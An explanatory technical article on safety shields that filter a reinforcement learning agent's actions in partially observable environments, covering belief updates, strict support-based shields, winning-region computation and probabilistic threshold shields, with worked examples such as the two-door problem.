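# Action filtering and safety shields for reinforcement learning agents in partially observed environments

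## Screening actions when the true state is hidden

A safety shield, also called an action filter or safety filter, checks each action an automated agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces the action if it fails a safety test. Researchers have developed shields mainly for agents that use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error and some trials can do damage.

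A shield can check actions most easily when it has the exact state of the environment. With a delivery drone's precise position, for instance, it can rule out every move that could end in a wall. Often the exact state is unavailable. A neural network that reads camera images may misjudge an aircraft's position on the runway, and a robot in an office building may be in a corridor that looks like several others. The shield must then rely only on the history of the agent's actions and sensor readings.

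### The learning loop and the place of the shield

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Over many steps, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. It learns what an action does by trying it, so an untrained agent will sooner or later try harmful ones. Training does not remove this risk. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

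Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety properties in running reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to outside inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) then introduced them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Könighofer and colleagues place shielding within supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller may disable some actions of a lower-level one, and note that Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently arrived at a similar method for continuous systems.

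The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues requires a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. Before learning starts, an algorithm treats the environment as an opponent and computes the situations in which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such situation. In one example, a water tank must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit, and the agent could not close the valve in time to prevent this.

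A designer can put the shield on either side of the agent's choice:

- Before the choice, the shield hands the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent picks from it. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding; later work calls it pre-shielding.
- After the choice, the shield lets a safe action through unchanged and substitutes a safe one for an unsafe one. This is post-posed shielding, or post-shielding.

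Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learner, and it is simple to add when the learning algorithm already accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, the agent may propose one action and see the consequences of another, which complicates training. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how to convert between the two in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A pre-shield can be built from a post-shield by allowing only the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield can be built from a pre-shield by passing every choice the pre-shield allows and replacing the rest with safe actions.

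Two other approaches to safe reinforcement learning change the agent's objective instead of filtering its actions. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty when the agent does harm. The agent then avoids harm only where the penalty outweighs the gain, and without outside knowledge it has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it. Constrained learning adds a second quantity, called a cost, and requires the agent to keep the expected cost below a limit while maximising reward. Individual runs can still cause serious harm because the limit applies to the average. A shield screens each action, both during and after training. However, someone has to supply a model of the environment, and the shield's guarantee holds only as far as that model is correct.

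### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the state of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence, drawing on earlier work in operations research. It has these parts:

- a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations;
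- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Without the observations, and with the state in plain view, this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning.

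The agent cannot read off the state, but from the model and its history it can compute a belief: a probability for each state, given all past actions and observations. Write $b(s)$ for the current belief in state $s$. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state $s'$, before accounting for the new observation. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then weights each state by how well it fits that observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

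Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the formula with a row of four cells. The agent recognises the third cell, the goal, on arrival, but the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth cell rises to 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think that it is at the eastern end, even though every observation was the same.

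The belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail of the history would improve the agent's estimate of the current state. A shield with perfect perception assigns a set of permitted actions to each state. For imperfect perception, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) defines a shield that assigns permitted actions to each history of actions and observations. Because histories grow without end, a practical shield keeps a summary of the history and updates it at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate state estimator to supply this summary to the shield. The summary can be the full belief or, more coarsely, the set of states that remain possible.

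### The two-door problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate POMDPs with the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening doesn't move the tiger. It produces a sound that seems to come from the left or the right, and this indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. In the original version, the tiger is placed behind a random door after each opening, and play continues. For questions of safety, it is enough to end the episode when the agent opens a door.

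Let $b$ be the probability that the hazard is on the left, and start from even odds. The agent listens and hears it on the left. The hazard has not moved, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the update gives

$$b' = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

If the agent listens again and hears the same side, the belief rises to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.970. A third agreeing sound raises it to about 0.995. Each sound multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or roughly 5.7, so a left sound and a right sound cancel, and the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard one side than the other.

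The example also shows why penalties give no guarantee. If the agent has a single decision left, opening the right door is worth $10b - 100(1-b)$ points on average, which is better than listening once $b$ exceeds 0.9. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 moves that threshold to about 0.989, and no finite penalty moves it to 1. For an agent that keeps playing indefinitely and discounts later rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two observations. An agent following this optimal policy opens a door at a belief of 0.970 and so meets the hazard in about 3 of every 100 openings.

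### Why the latest observation is not enough

The simplest filter estimates the state from the current observation alone. In the two-door problem, it starts from even odds at every sound, so its estimate can only be 0.85 or 0.15, whereas the full belief, which uses the whole history, can take many more values.

| Sounds heard, in order | Probability that the hazard is on the left, from the full history | The same, from the latest sound only |
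|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| left, left | 0.970 | 0.85 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| right, right, left | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The last row is dangerous because the filter rates the right-hand door as 85% safe when the evidence as a whole makes it 85% likely to hide the hazard. Changing the safety threshold does not help much. With a threshold of 0.85 or lower, the filter lets the agent open a door after any single sound, and with a higher threshold it never lets the agent open a door, however many sounds agree.

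Remembering only the most probable state is also not enough, because the agent's best guess is the same after one sound from the left as after three, although it is more reliable after three. The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on its sensors. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy had to wait until one side led by five sounds instead of two.

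Scarbro and Mangal tested memoryless shields against shields with memory in larger simulations. They put each shield in front of the same trained controller, ran each setting 200 times, and counted runs that failed, runs that got stuck because the shield blocked every action, and runs that ended safely. In a task based on a taxiing aircraft with a noisy vision system, the memoryless shield at its lowest-failure setting failed in 8.5% of runs and got stuck in the other 91.5%, so none ended safely. A shield that kept a full belief failed more often at its own lowest-failure setting, in 35.5% of runs, but 49% of its runs ended safely. In a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only 3 different observations, the memoryless shield got stuck in 98 to 99% of runs and the belief-based one in 52%. In these comparisons, memory made the shield get stuck less often but did not lower the failure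 rate.

How much memory helps a shield depends on the task. In a pole-balancing problem, where one observation nearly identifies the state, about 97 to 99% of runs ended safely with every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run there. In a refuelling task, the memoryless shield had the highest share of safe runs, about 97% at a low threshold, although the observations hid the variables that mattered most for safety. The controller in that task had learned from the full history, which may explain why a shield that rarely intervened did so little harm.

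### What the agent must reach and avoid

To ask whether an action is safe, one first has to say what the agent should achieve and what it must prevent. A common form is the reach-avoid specification, which names a set of goal states and a set of forbidden states. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, count a policy as winning from a belief $b$ if, starting from $b$,

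$$\Pr(\text{reach a forbidden state}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\text{reach a goal state}) = 1.$$

The agent must reach the goal "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than certainty. A robot that keeps pushing at a sticking gate, and gets through nine times in ten, satisfies this condition because an endless series of failures is possible but has probability zero. In an MDP, if any policy can meet such a specification, then so can one that looks only at the current state. Junges and colleagues note that policies without memory no longer suffice in a POMDP.

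The specification includes a goal because an agent in front of the two doors could avoid the hazard forever just by listening. Carr and colleagues add that a shield that only enforces avoidance can let the agent wander into a dead end, where the shield must block every action. Requiring that the goal stay reachable keeps the agent out of these dead ends, though the agent must still reach the goal through its own choices.

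In the two-door example, the forbidden outcome is opening the door with the hazard behind it, and the goal is to open the door with the reward. If the true state were observable, the shield would block only the hazardous door. After two sounds from the left, the shield has only a belief of 0.970 that the hazard is behind the left door. Listening again is harmless but opens neither door, and opening the right door is very probably safe. Which of these actions the shield permits depends on its safety standard. A strict shield permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the history, while a looser one permits actions whose probability of harm is below a set threshold.

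## Actions that are safe in every possible state

A strict shield allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the agent's history. It needs only the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability under the agent's belief. After two sounds from the left in the two-door problem, the support contains both states, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in both, even though their probabilities are 0.970 and 0.030.

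### Keeping track of the possible states

Let $B$ be the current support, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new support is

$$B' = \Big(\bigcup_{s \in B} \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\Big) \cap \{s' : s' \text{ can produce } o\}.$$

The shield collects every state that the action could have led to from any state in $B$, then removes the states that cannot produce the observation. As Carr and colleagues point out, this calculation uses only the graph of the POMDP, meaning the list of possible transitions and observations, so nobody has to estimate their probabilities.

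This simplification loses information because the support shrinks only when evidence makes a state impossible, not when it makes one unlikely. In the previous section's row of four cells, two moves east without seeing the goal raised the belief in the fourth cell to 0.736, but the support still contains all three ordinary cells because any move may have gone the wrong way. If moves never failed, the first move would cut the support to the second and fourth cells, and the second move would leave only the fourth cell.

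### Why the probabilities drop out

Take a policy $\sigma$ that chooses actions from the observed history, and start it with belief $b$. Its probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is an average over the possible starting states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\sigma(\text{forbidden}) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^\sigma(\text{forbidden}).$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if the policy has no chance of reaching a forbidden state from any state in the support. The probability of reaching the goal is an average of the same kind, so it equals 1 only if the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state in the support. Neither condition depends on the sizes of the weights $b(s)$, as long as they are positive. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support, so whether a belief is winning depends only on its support. Junges and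 colleagues state this as a lemma and trace it to earlier work on games, *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007).

By the same reasoning, removing states from a winning support leaves a winning support, but merging two winning supports may not produce one. An agent that knew the hazard was on the left would open the right door, and an agent that knew it was on the right would open the left door. When both states are possible, the agent has to make the same choice in both, and neither door is safe in both. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, call this the common policy issue. In their example, a planner that scores each state separately rates two actions as equally good when only one of them is optimal.

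### The winning region and its shield

A winning region $W$ is a set of belief supports from each of which some policy satisfies the specification. Given such a region, the shield permits these actions in support $B$:

$$\nu(B) = \{a : \text{every support that can follow } B \text{ after action } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

A rule that assigns a set of actions instead of a single one is a permissive policy. The agent may use any method to choose among the permitted actions, such as consulting its full history, running a neural network or flipping a coin. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same definition for shields assembled from parts.

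The proof that the shield prevents harm is by induction on the steps of a run. At the start, the true state is in the support, and the support is in $W$. No support in $W$ contains a forbidden state, so the true state is not forbidden. The agent then takes an admissible action. The update rule keeps every state that could have resulted, so the new support contains the true state, and the definition of $\nu$ ensures that the new support is also in $W$. The same argument applies at every later step. The agent only has to choose admissible actions, so the proof covers untrained agents as well as trained ones. It assumes that the model lists every transition that can occur, and a later section discusses what happens when the list is incomplete.

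This argument covers only the actions that the shield allows, so it also holds for a shield that allows none. A shield designed only to avoid forbidden states can end up blocking every available action. Suppose the shield for the water tank in the previous section checked only one second ahead. At 94 litres it would let the agent open the valve, because the level could rise no higher than 96. Two seconds later the level could be 98, the valve would have to stay open for another second, and the shield would have to block the only available action. To prevent this, the region must be deadlock-free: every support in it must have at least one action that keeps the agent inside. Junges and colleagues note that a deadlock-free region is enough if the specification only requires the agent to avoid forbidden states.

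Reaching a goal requires more than avoiding unsafe states. Junges and colleagues call a region productive if every support in it has a path to the goal and the actions along that path cannot lead out of the region. A productive region is also deadlock-free. Because the shield can only remove actions, however, the agent might still move back and forth between two harmless cells forever. Junges and colleagues therefore add a fairness condition that in any support that recurs infinitely often, the agent must take every admissible action infinitely often. Most reinforcement learning agents meet this condition while they explore, because they give each admissible action some minimum probability, but a trained agent that always takes its highest-ranked action may not.

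The condition works because the number of supports is finite. If some path to the goal is open wherever the agent may be, then for some number of steps $n$ and probability $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent always has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of reaching the goal within the next $n$ steps. The chance that it has not reached the goal after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which falls to zero as $k$ grows. Carr and colleagues point out that this sets no upper limit on how long the agent may take.

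A method that promises to reach the goal must check separately that a path is open from each state in the support. An example in Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows why. A system moves from its starting state into state 1 or state 2, which look the same to the agent. From state 1 it may go on to state 3, which the agent recognises, but once in state 2 it stays there forever. Until the agent sees state 3, its support is {1, 2}, and from that support state 3 always remains possible. A calculation that treats supports as the only states therefore gives a probability of 1 for reaching state 3, even though runs that enter state 2 never reach it. In the original example state 3 is unsafe, but the same error would arise if it were the goal.

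### Computing the region

With enough time and memory, an algorithm can find the largest winning region by elimination:

1. List every support that contains no forbidden state.
2. Delete each support in which every action could lead to a support that is not on the list.
3. Delete each support that contains a state from which no path to the goal remains, counting only actions that cannot lead off the list.
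4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For an avoid-only specification, step 3 is unnecessary. The algorithm in effect works on a fully observable model, the belief-support MDP, in which each state is a support of the original POMDP. Its size is a problem because $n$ states that produce the same observation form $2^n - 1$ possible supports. One of the test problems of Junges and colleagues has only 65 states but about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports.

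No algorithm can avoid this growth on every problem. Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, which means an algorithm can do it in exponential time and some problems require exponential time whatever the method. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger completed the proof and also showed that a winning policy may need exponentially many memory states. With full observation, the same decision takes only polynomial time. The methods below rely on real problems seldom coming near this worst case.

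Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so an algorithm can store only the largest winning supports and leave the rest implicit. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* uses such collections, called antichains, to solve games without building the full model of supports.

Decision diagrams are another way to avoid listing supports one by one. A support can be written as a string of bits, with one bit for each state of the POMDP. A decision diagram stores a large set of these strings as a graph in which strings with common parts share nodes. Junges and colleagues encode each transition in two stages. The action first produces one of the observations possible from the current support, and the second stage updates all the bits at once. They pass this encoding to Storm, a standard program for verifying probabilistic models. The method searches for the largest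 region, but within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory it finished on only 3 of 12 test problems, in 6, 219 and 400 seconds.

### Searching for simple policies

Many problems with an enormous number of supports have a simple winning policy. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, search for such policies directly. They translate the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, and give it to a general-purpose solver. For a policy that looks only at the current observation, the variables record which actions the policy may take on each observation, which states it can reach, and which states have a path to the goal of at most $k$ steps. In the version that Junges and colleagues use, the conditions are:

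- the policy has at least one action for every observation;
- it can reach every state in the starting support, and whenever it can reach a state, it can also reach every possible result of its actions there;
- it can reach no forbidden state;
- every state it can reach has a path to the goal of at most $k$ steps.

The last condition applies to single states and so avoids the error in the example with states 1, 2 and 3. To give the policy some memory, Chatterjee and colleagues add a few memory states and use the solver to determine how the policy updates them. For a fixed amount of memory the problem is NP-complete, but SAT solvers often work well on problems of this class.

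Experiments compared the SAT method with a solver that builds the supports explicitly, allowing 30 minutes for each problem. In a task where a robot crosses a grid with barriers and traps, the explicit solver took 129 seconds on the smallest version, which had 3,573 states, and the SAT method took 0.6 seconds. The explicit solver ran out of time on all eight larger versions, whereas the SAT method solved versions with up to 39,273 states, taking about 19 minutes on the largest. In a task where a robot must escape a pursuer, the SAT method found a policy with five memory states and proved that four are not enough.

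This method has two drawbacks for building shields. The user has to guess the amount of memory and the path length $k$. The solver also returns only one policy from one starting point, so a shield built from it would block many safe actions.

Junges and colleagues also search for simple policies, but they repeat the search, working backwards from the goal. In each round, the solver looks for a policy that wins from some support not yet in the winning region. The algorithm adds the new supports to the region and turns the policy into a shortcut, an extra action that commits the agent to following that policy from then on. Later rounds can use the shortcuts, so simple policies combine into ones that need a good deal of memory.

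Their example is a small maze. A corridor runs along the top, and branches lead down from its left end, middle and right end. The goal is at the bottom of the middle branch, and traps lie at the bottom of the other two. Halfway down, the three branches look the same. An agent that starts halfway down a side branch must go up, but at the same point in the middle branch it must go down, so it cannot win without memory. An agent that starts at either end of the corridor can win without memory, so the algorithm can find that policy first. In a later round, it finds a policy for the side branches, which is to go up to the corridor and then take the shortcut of switching to the first policy.

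The algorithm replaces the fixed path length $k$ with a number for each state that must decrease along some path to the goal, so paths can have any length. It also reuses most of its logical conditions from one round to the next. The method is sound because the region it has found is a valid winning region whenever it stops. It is not complete, because the search ends when no simple policy adds anything new and may miss winning supports that need a more complicated policy. Adding memory to the model would eventually find them, but would make the search much larger. Missing a support makes a shield more restrictive but no less safe, because the shield keeps the agent away from that support.

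### How far the methods reach

Junges and colleagues ran their tests on one core of a laptop. The table gives the larger version of each of their six tasks. In Rocks, a robot must collect a valuable rock and avoid a dangerous one. In Refuel, a rover with limited energy and noisy readings crosses a grid. In Evade, the robot must get past a faster agent. In Avoid, it must keep away from patrols, and in Intercept, it must catch an agent before that agent leaves. In Obstacle, it must find an exit among traps while observing only whether it is at a trap or the exit.

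| Task | States | Belief supports | Winning supports found | Time to first winning policy | Time to full region | First policy, earlier SAT method with hand-tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | none in 15 min |
| Refuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 2 s | 3 s | under 1 s |
| Evade | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | 270 s |
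| Avoid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | 53 s |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 2 s | 86 s | 1 s |
| Obstacle | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | under 1 s | 30 s | 195 s |

The number of supports poorly predicts the running time. Refuel has about a hundred million times as many supports as Evade, yet the algorithm finished it about 200 times faster. The earlier SAT method sometimes found a first policy faster than this algorithm when its settings were tuned by hand. With the same settings for every problem (two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps), it produced a policy on only 4 of the 12 versions.

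Running the search to the end matters for a shield because a larger region blocks fewer safe actions. In Rocks, the region held about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ supports when the algorithm first found a winning policy from the initial support, and $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ when it finished. Junges and colleagues report that the finished regions on these tasks matched the largest possible ones, so the algorithm's incompleteness did no visible harm. They could make this comparison only on the few problems that the decision-diagram method could solve. They also had an agent choose at random among the actions that the finished shields allowed. It never entered a forbidden state and always reached the goal eventually, although it often took many steps.

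### Continuous positions and controls

All of these methods need a finite list of states and actions. A drone's altitude and steering angle vary continuously, so there may be infinitely many supports. Researchers in program synthesis treat such cases as partially observable safety games, in which an opponent, instead of chance, picks what happens after each action. For an avoid-only specification, the same actions are safe in both cases, because the opponent can choose any outcome that chance can produce. The answer can differ when the agent must reach a goal, because an opponent could hold the sticking gate in the previous section shut forever, whereas it eventually opens if chance decides.

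Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, describe a method for games with continuous states and actions. In their introductory example, a robot flies towards a wall with two openings, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It reads its altitude once, from a beacon that is wrong by exactly 1, and never finds out whether the reading is too high or too low. If the beacon reads 1.5, the true altitude is 0.5 or 2.5, and both lead through an opening. To pass safely, the robot only has to remember the reading, add its later movements to it, and steer the total to between 1 and 2. An agent can therefore act safely without knowing which state it is in, as long as some action is safe in every possible state.

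The method first determines what the controller should remember, then how it should act. It explores all histories up to a certain length and computes the set of possible states after each. Many of these sets have the same form and differ only in a few numbers, such as the corrected beacon reading, and those numbers become the controller's memory. The safety proof depends on which states the memory values stand for. If the robot's memory stood for "any altitude within 1 of the total", that range would still include the true altitude, but it would also include altitudes at which the robot hits the wall, and the proof would fail.

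The algorithm then solves an ordinary game with full information, in which the positions are memory values. To show that the result is safe, it needs a certificate that meets three conditions:

- the initial memory value covers every possible starting state;
- every state that a winning memory value covers is safe;
- after the controller's action and any response by the environment, the updated memory value is again winning and covers the new state.

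The step-by-step proof for the shield above also works for these conditions, with memory values in place of supports. If no certificate exists for the learned memory, the algorithm explores longer histories and tries again.

Pan and colleagues tested their program, Verena, on 30 problems in drone control, robot navigation, lander descent and network congestion control, which they adapted from earlier work because no standard set existed. Solving a problem meant either finding a safe controller or proving that none exists, and 10 of the 30 had no safe controller. Verena solved 29 within the limit of 300 seconds, taking a median of 15.6 seconds and at most 218. On problems with a finite number of actions, they compared Verena with SPIAR, an earlier program that lists the actions one by one. As the number of actions grew, Verena's time rose only a little, while SPIAR exceeded the limit on the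 larger versions of two of the three tasks.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using 45 problems. The full program solved 44. When its memory kept only the last two observations, the program solved 27, and keeping a third did not help. This agrees with the earlier finding that a shield without enough history gets stuck. When the program did not learn what the memory values stand for, it solved only 6.

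Verena is not guaranteed to finish, because no algorithm can solve every safety game with infinitely many states, even with full observation. It also produces a single controller, not a shield. However, a shield could use Verena's set of winning memory values as a winning region and allow any action after which the memory can stay in that set.

### The two-door problem under this standard

In the two-door problem, the agent starts with both states in its support. Suppose it listens and hears the hazard on the left. This sound has probability 0.85 if the hazard is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Both probabilities are above zero, so the update rules out neither state. The same is true for every later sound, so the support never changes while the agent listens.

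The hazard may be on the left or the right, so opening either door could release it. A shield that only enforces avoidance therefore blocks both doors and allows the agent to listen forever. If the specification also requires reaching the goal, no winning region contains the agent's initial support, because every policy that reaches the goal must risk opening a door. Listening leads back to the same losing support, so a shield built for the full specification blocks listening too, which leaves the agent with no allowed action from the start.

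The shield keeps blocking the right-hand door however many sounds come from the left. After ten sounds from the left and none from the right, the door is still blocked, although the probability that the hazard is on the right is about 1 in 34 million. Raising the microphone's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.999999 does not change this result. It changes only when the accuracy is exactly 1, because a single sound then removes a state from the support.

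A much poorer sensor could solve the problem if its signals were conclusive. Suppose a lamp above the hazardous door flashes on 1 step in 100, and the other lamp never flashes. The agent waits 100 steps on average for a flash, which shrinks the support to a single state, and the shield then allows the other door. The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 and never meets the hazard. The Rocks task of Junges and colleagues also has a winning policy because the robot can find out for certain, from a neighbouring cell, whether a rock is dangerous. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which every state the system enters has some chance of producing a signal that identifies it with certainty.

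Without such announcements, a gap opens between succeeding with probability 1 and succeeding with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. In the two-door problem, the agent can wait until one side leads by $n$ sounds and then open the other door. It succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.85^n}{0.85^n + 0.15^n},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows but never reaches it. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give an example with the same structure. An agent without useful observations can wait or commit, committing too early is fatal, and each wait makes it more likely that committing is safe. They call a problem of this kind limit-sure winning. In an MDP, where the agent sees the state, every limit-sure problem can also be won with probability 1, and the 2025 paper proves that the same is true of revealing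 POMDPs. In other POMDPs the two notions come apart.

The strict standard is easier to check than more lenient ones. An algorithm can decide for any POMDP whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1, or compute the best achievable probability, even approximately. Under the strict standard, the designer also doesn't have to choose a probability threshold, which Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies argue is hard to set even where a probability below 1 would do, because every model is a simplification. Requiring zero risk per action also keeps the total risk at zero over a million actions, whereas even a small risk per action would add up.

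The drawback is that the shield's decisions depend on which probabilities the designer sets to exactly zero. Designers often model sensor noise as a bell curve, which gives every reading some probability in every state. No reading can then remove a state from the support, so a precise instrument helps the shield no more than a useless one. If the designer cuts off the far ends of the curve, readings can remove states and the shield begins to allow actions, but its guarantee then holds only if readings beyond the cutoff never occur. The standard therefore suits problems where sensors sometimes give a definite answer or where their errors have firm limits, as in the robot and beacon example, but not problems where readings only make some states less likely without ruling them out.

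The winning supports still give lower bounds in those problems. Zhou and colleagues call a belief partially winning if its support is not winning but contains a smaller support that is. After two sounds from the left, the belief assigns probability 0.970 to the state with the hazard on the left. That state alone is a winning support, because the agent would open the right door. An agent that follows this plan succeeds with probability at least 0.970. Zhou and colleagues use such bounds as rewards for a planner. A shield could use them to decide when to let the agent open a door, if the designer accepts a risk of 0.030.

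## Allowing actions with a small probability of harm

Some problems have no winning region, which makes a strict shield useless. In the aircraft-taxiing task of Scarbro and Mangal, every belief support that can arise contains states with conflicting safety requirements. When they put the strict shield of Carr and colleagues in front of the controller, it blocked almost every run at the first step. In their grid with obstacles, the shield got stuck in 98 to 99% of runs.

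Chance can have the same effect even when the agent sees the true state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) that a policy with zero risk may not exist, and that requiring one when it does exist can keep the agent from exploring its environment. The alternative is to use the probabilities and accept a small risk.

### The threshold test

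The simplest such shield starts from one designed for an agent that sees the true state. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that this shield allows in state $s$. Under belief $b$, the probability that the true state is one in which $\Omega$ allows action $a$ is

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s\,:\,a \in \Omega(s)} b(s).$$

The new shield allows $a$ if $\phi_a(b) \ge \beta$, where $\beta$ is the risk threshold. Scarbro and Mangal call this a single-belief shield because it uses one belief computed from one estimate of the sensor's error rates.

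In the two-door problem, $\Omega$ allows listening in both states, the right door when the hazard is on the left, and the left door when the hazard is on the right. Listening therefore always scores 1, so the shield never gets stuck. The right door scores $b$, the probability that the hazard is on the left. With $\beta = 0.95$, the shield blocks the right door after one sound from the left, when $b = 0.85$, and allows it once the left leads by two sounds, when $b = 0.970$. In general, the required lead is the smallest whole number $n$ with

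$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{n} \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 0.95$ the right-hand side is 19. One sound gives odds of 5.7 and two give odds of 32. Every threshold above 0.85 and up to about 0.970 produces the same shield, because the belief cannot take a value between those two.

### What the threshold measures

The score $\phi_a(b)$ is the probability that $\Omega$ allows the action. It can differ from the probability that harm never follows, for several reasons.

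$\Omega$ may itself allow actions that carry some risk. Scarbro and Mangal define $\Omega$ to allow an action if the next state stays in a given set of safe states with probability at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the action scores 0.95, the guaranteed probability of a safe next state is only $0.95 \times 0.99$, or about 0.94.

The score can also be too pessimistic. The water-tank shield in the first section forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, but the tank overflows only if a high inflow coincides with a low outflow for three seconds. In a state where $\Omega$ forbids an action, safety is no longer certain, but harm may still be unlikely.

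A subtler gap arises because $\Omega$ is defined for an agent that will also see the state at the next step. Suppose the microphone hangs outside a room containing the two doors, and the only actions available inside are opening one door or the other. An agent that could see the hazard could enter safely in either state, so $\Omega$ allows entering in both, and entering scores 1 before the agent hears any sound. If the real agent then enters, each door has a 0.5 probability of being safe, so a shield with $\beta = 0.95$ blocks both. This is the common policy issue described in the previous section.

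Finally, the test does not count risk taken at earlier steps, so small risks accumulate. In the taxiing task, where $\gamma$ was 1, the single-belief shield failed in over a third of the 20-step runs even at its safest threshold. Errors in the estimated sensor rates may have caused some of these failures. The next section covers such errors and gives a lower bound on safety over a fixed number of steps.

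### Twenty rounds of the two-door problem

Suppose that the agent plays 20 rounds of the two-door problem, with the hazard behind a random door each time, and opens a door as soon as the shield permits. With $\beta = 0.95$, each opening is wrong with probability 0.0302, and the chance of at least one wrong opening is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0302)^{20} \approx 0.46.$$

| Risk threshold β | Lead the shield requires | Average sounds per round | Chance that an opening is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong opening in 20 rounds |
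|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5, up to 0.85 | 1 | 1.0 | 15% | 96% |
| up to 0.970 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% | 46% |
| up to 0.9945 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 10% |
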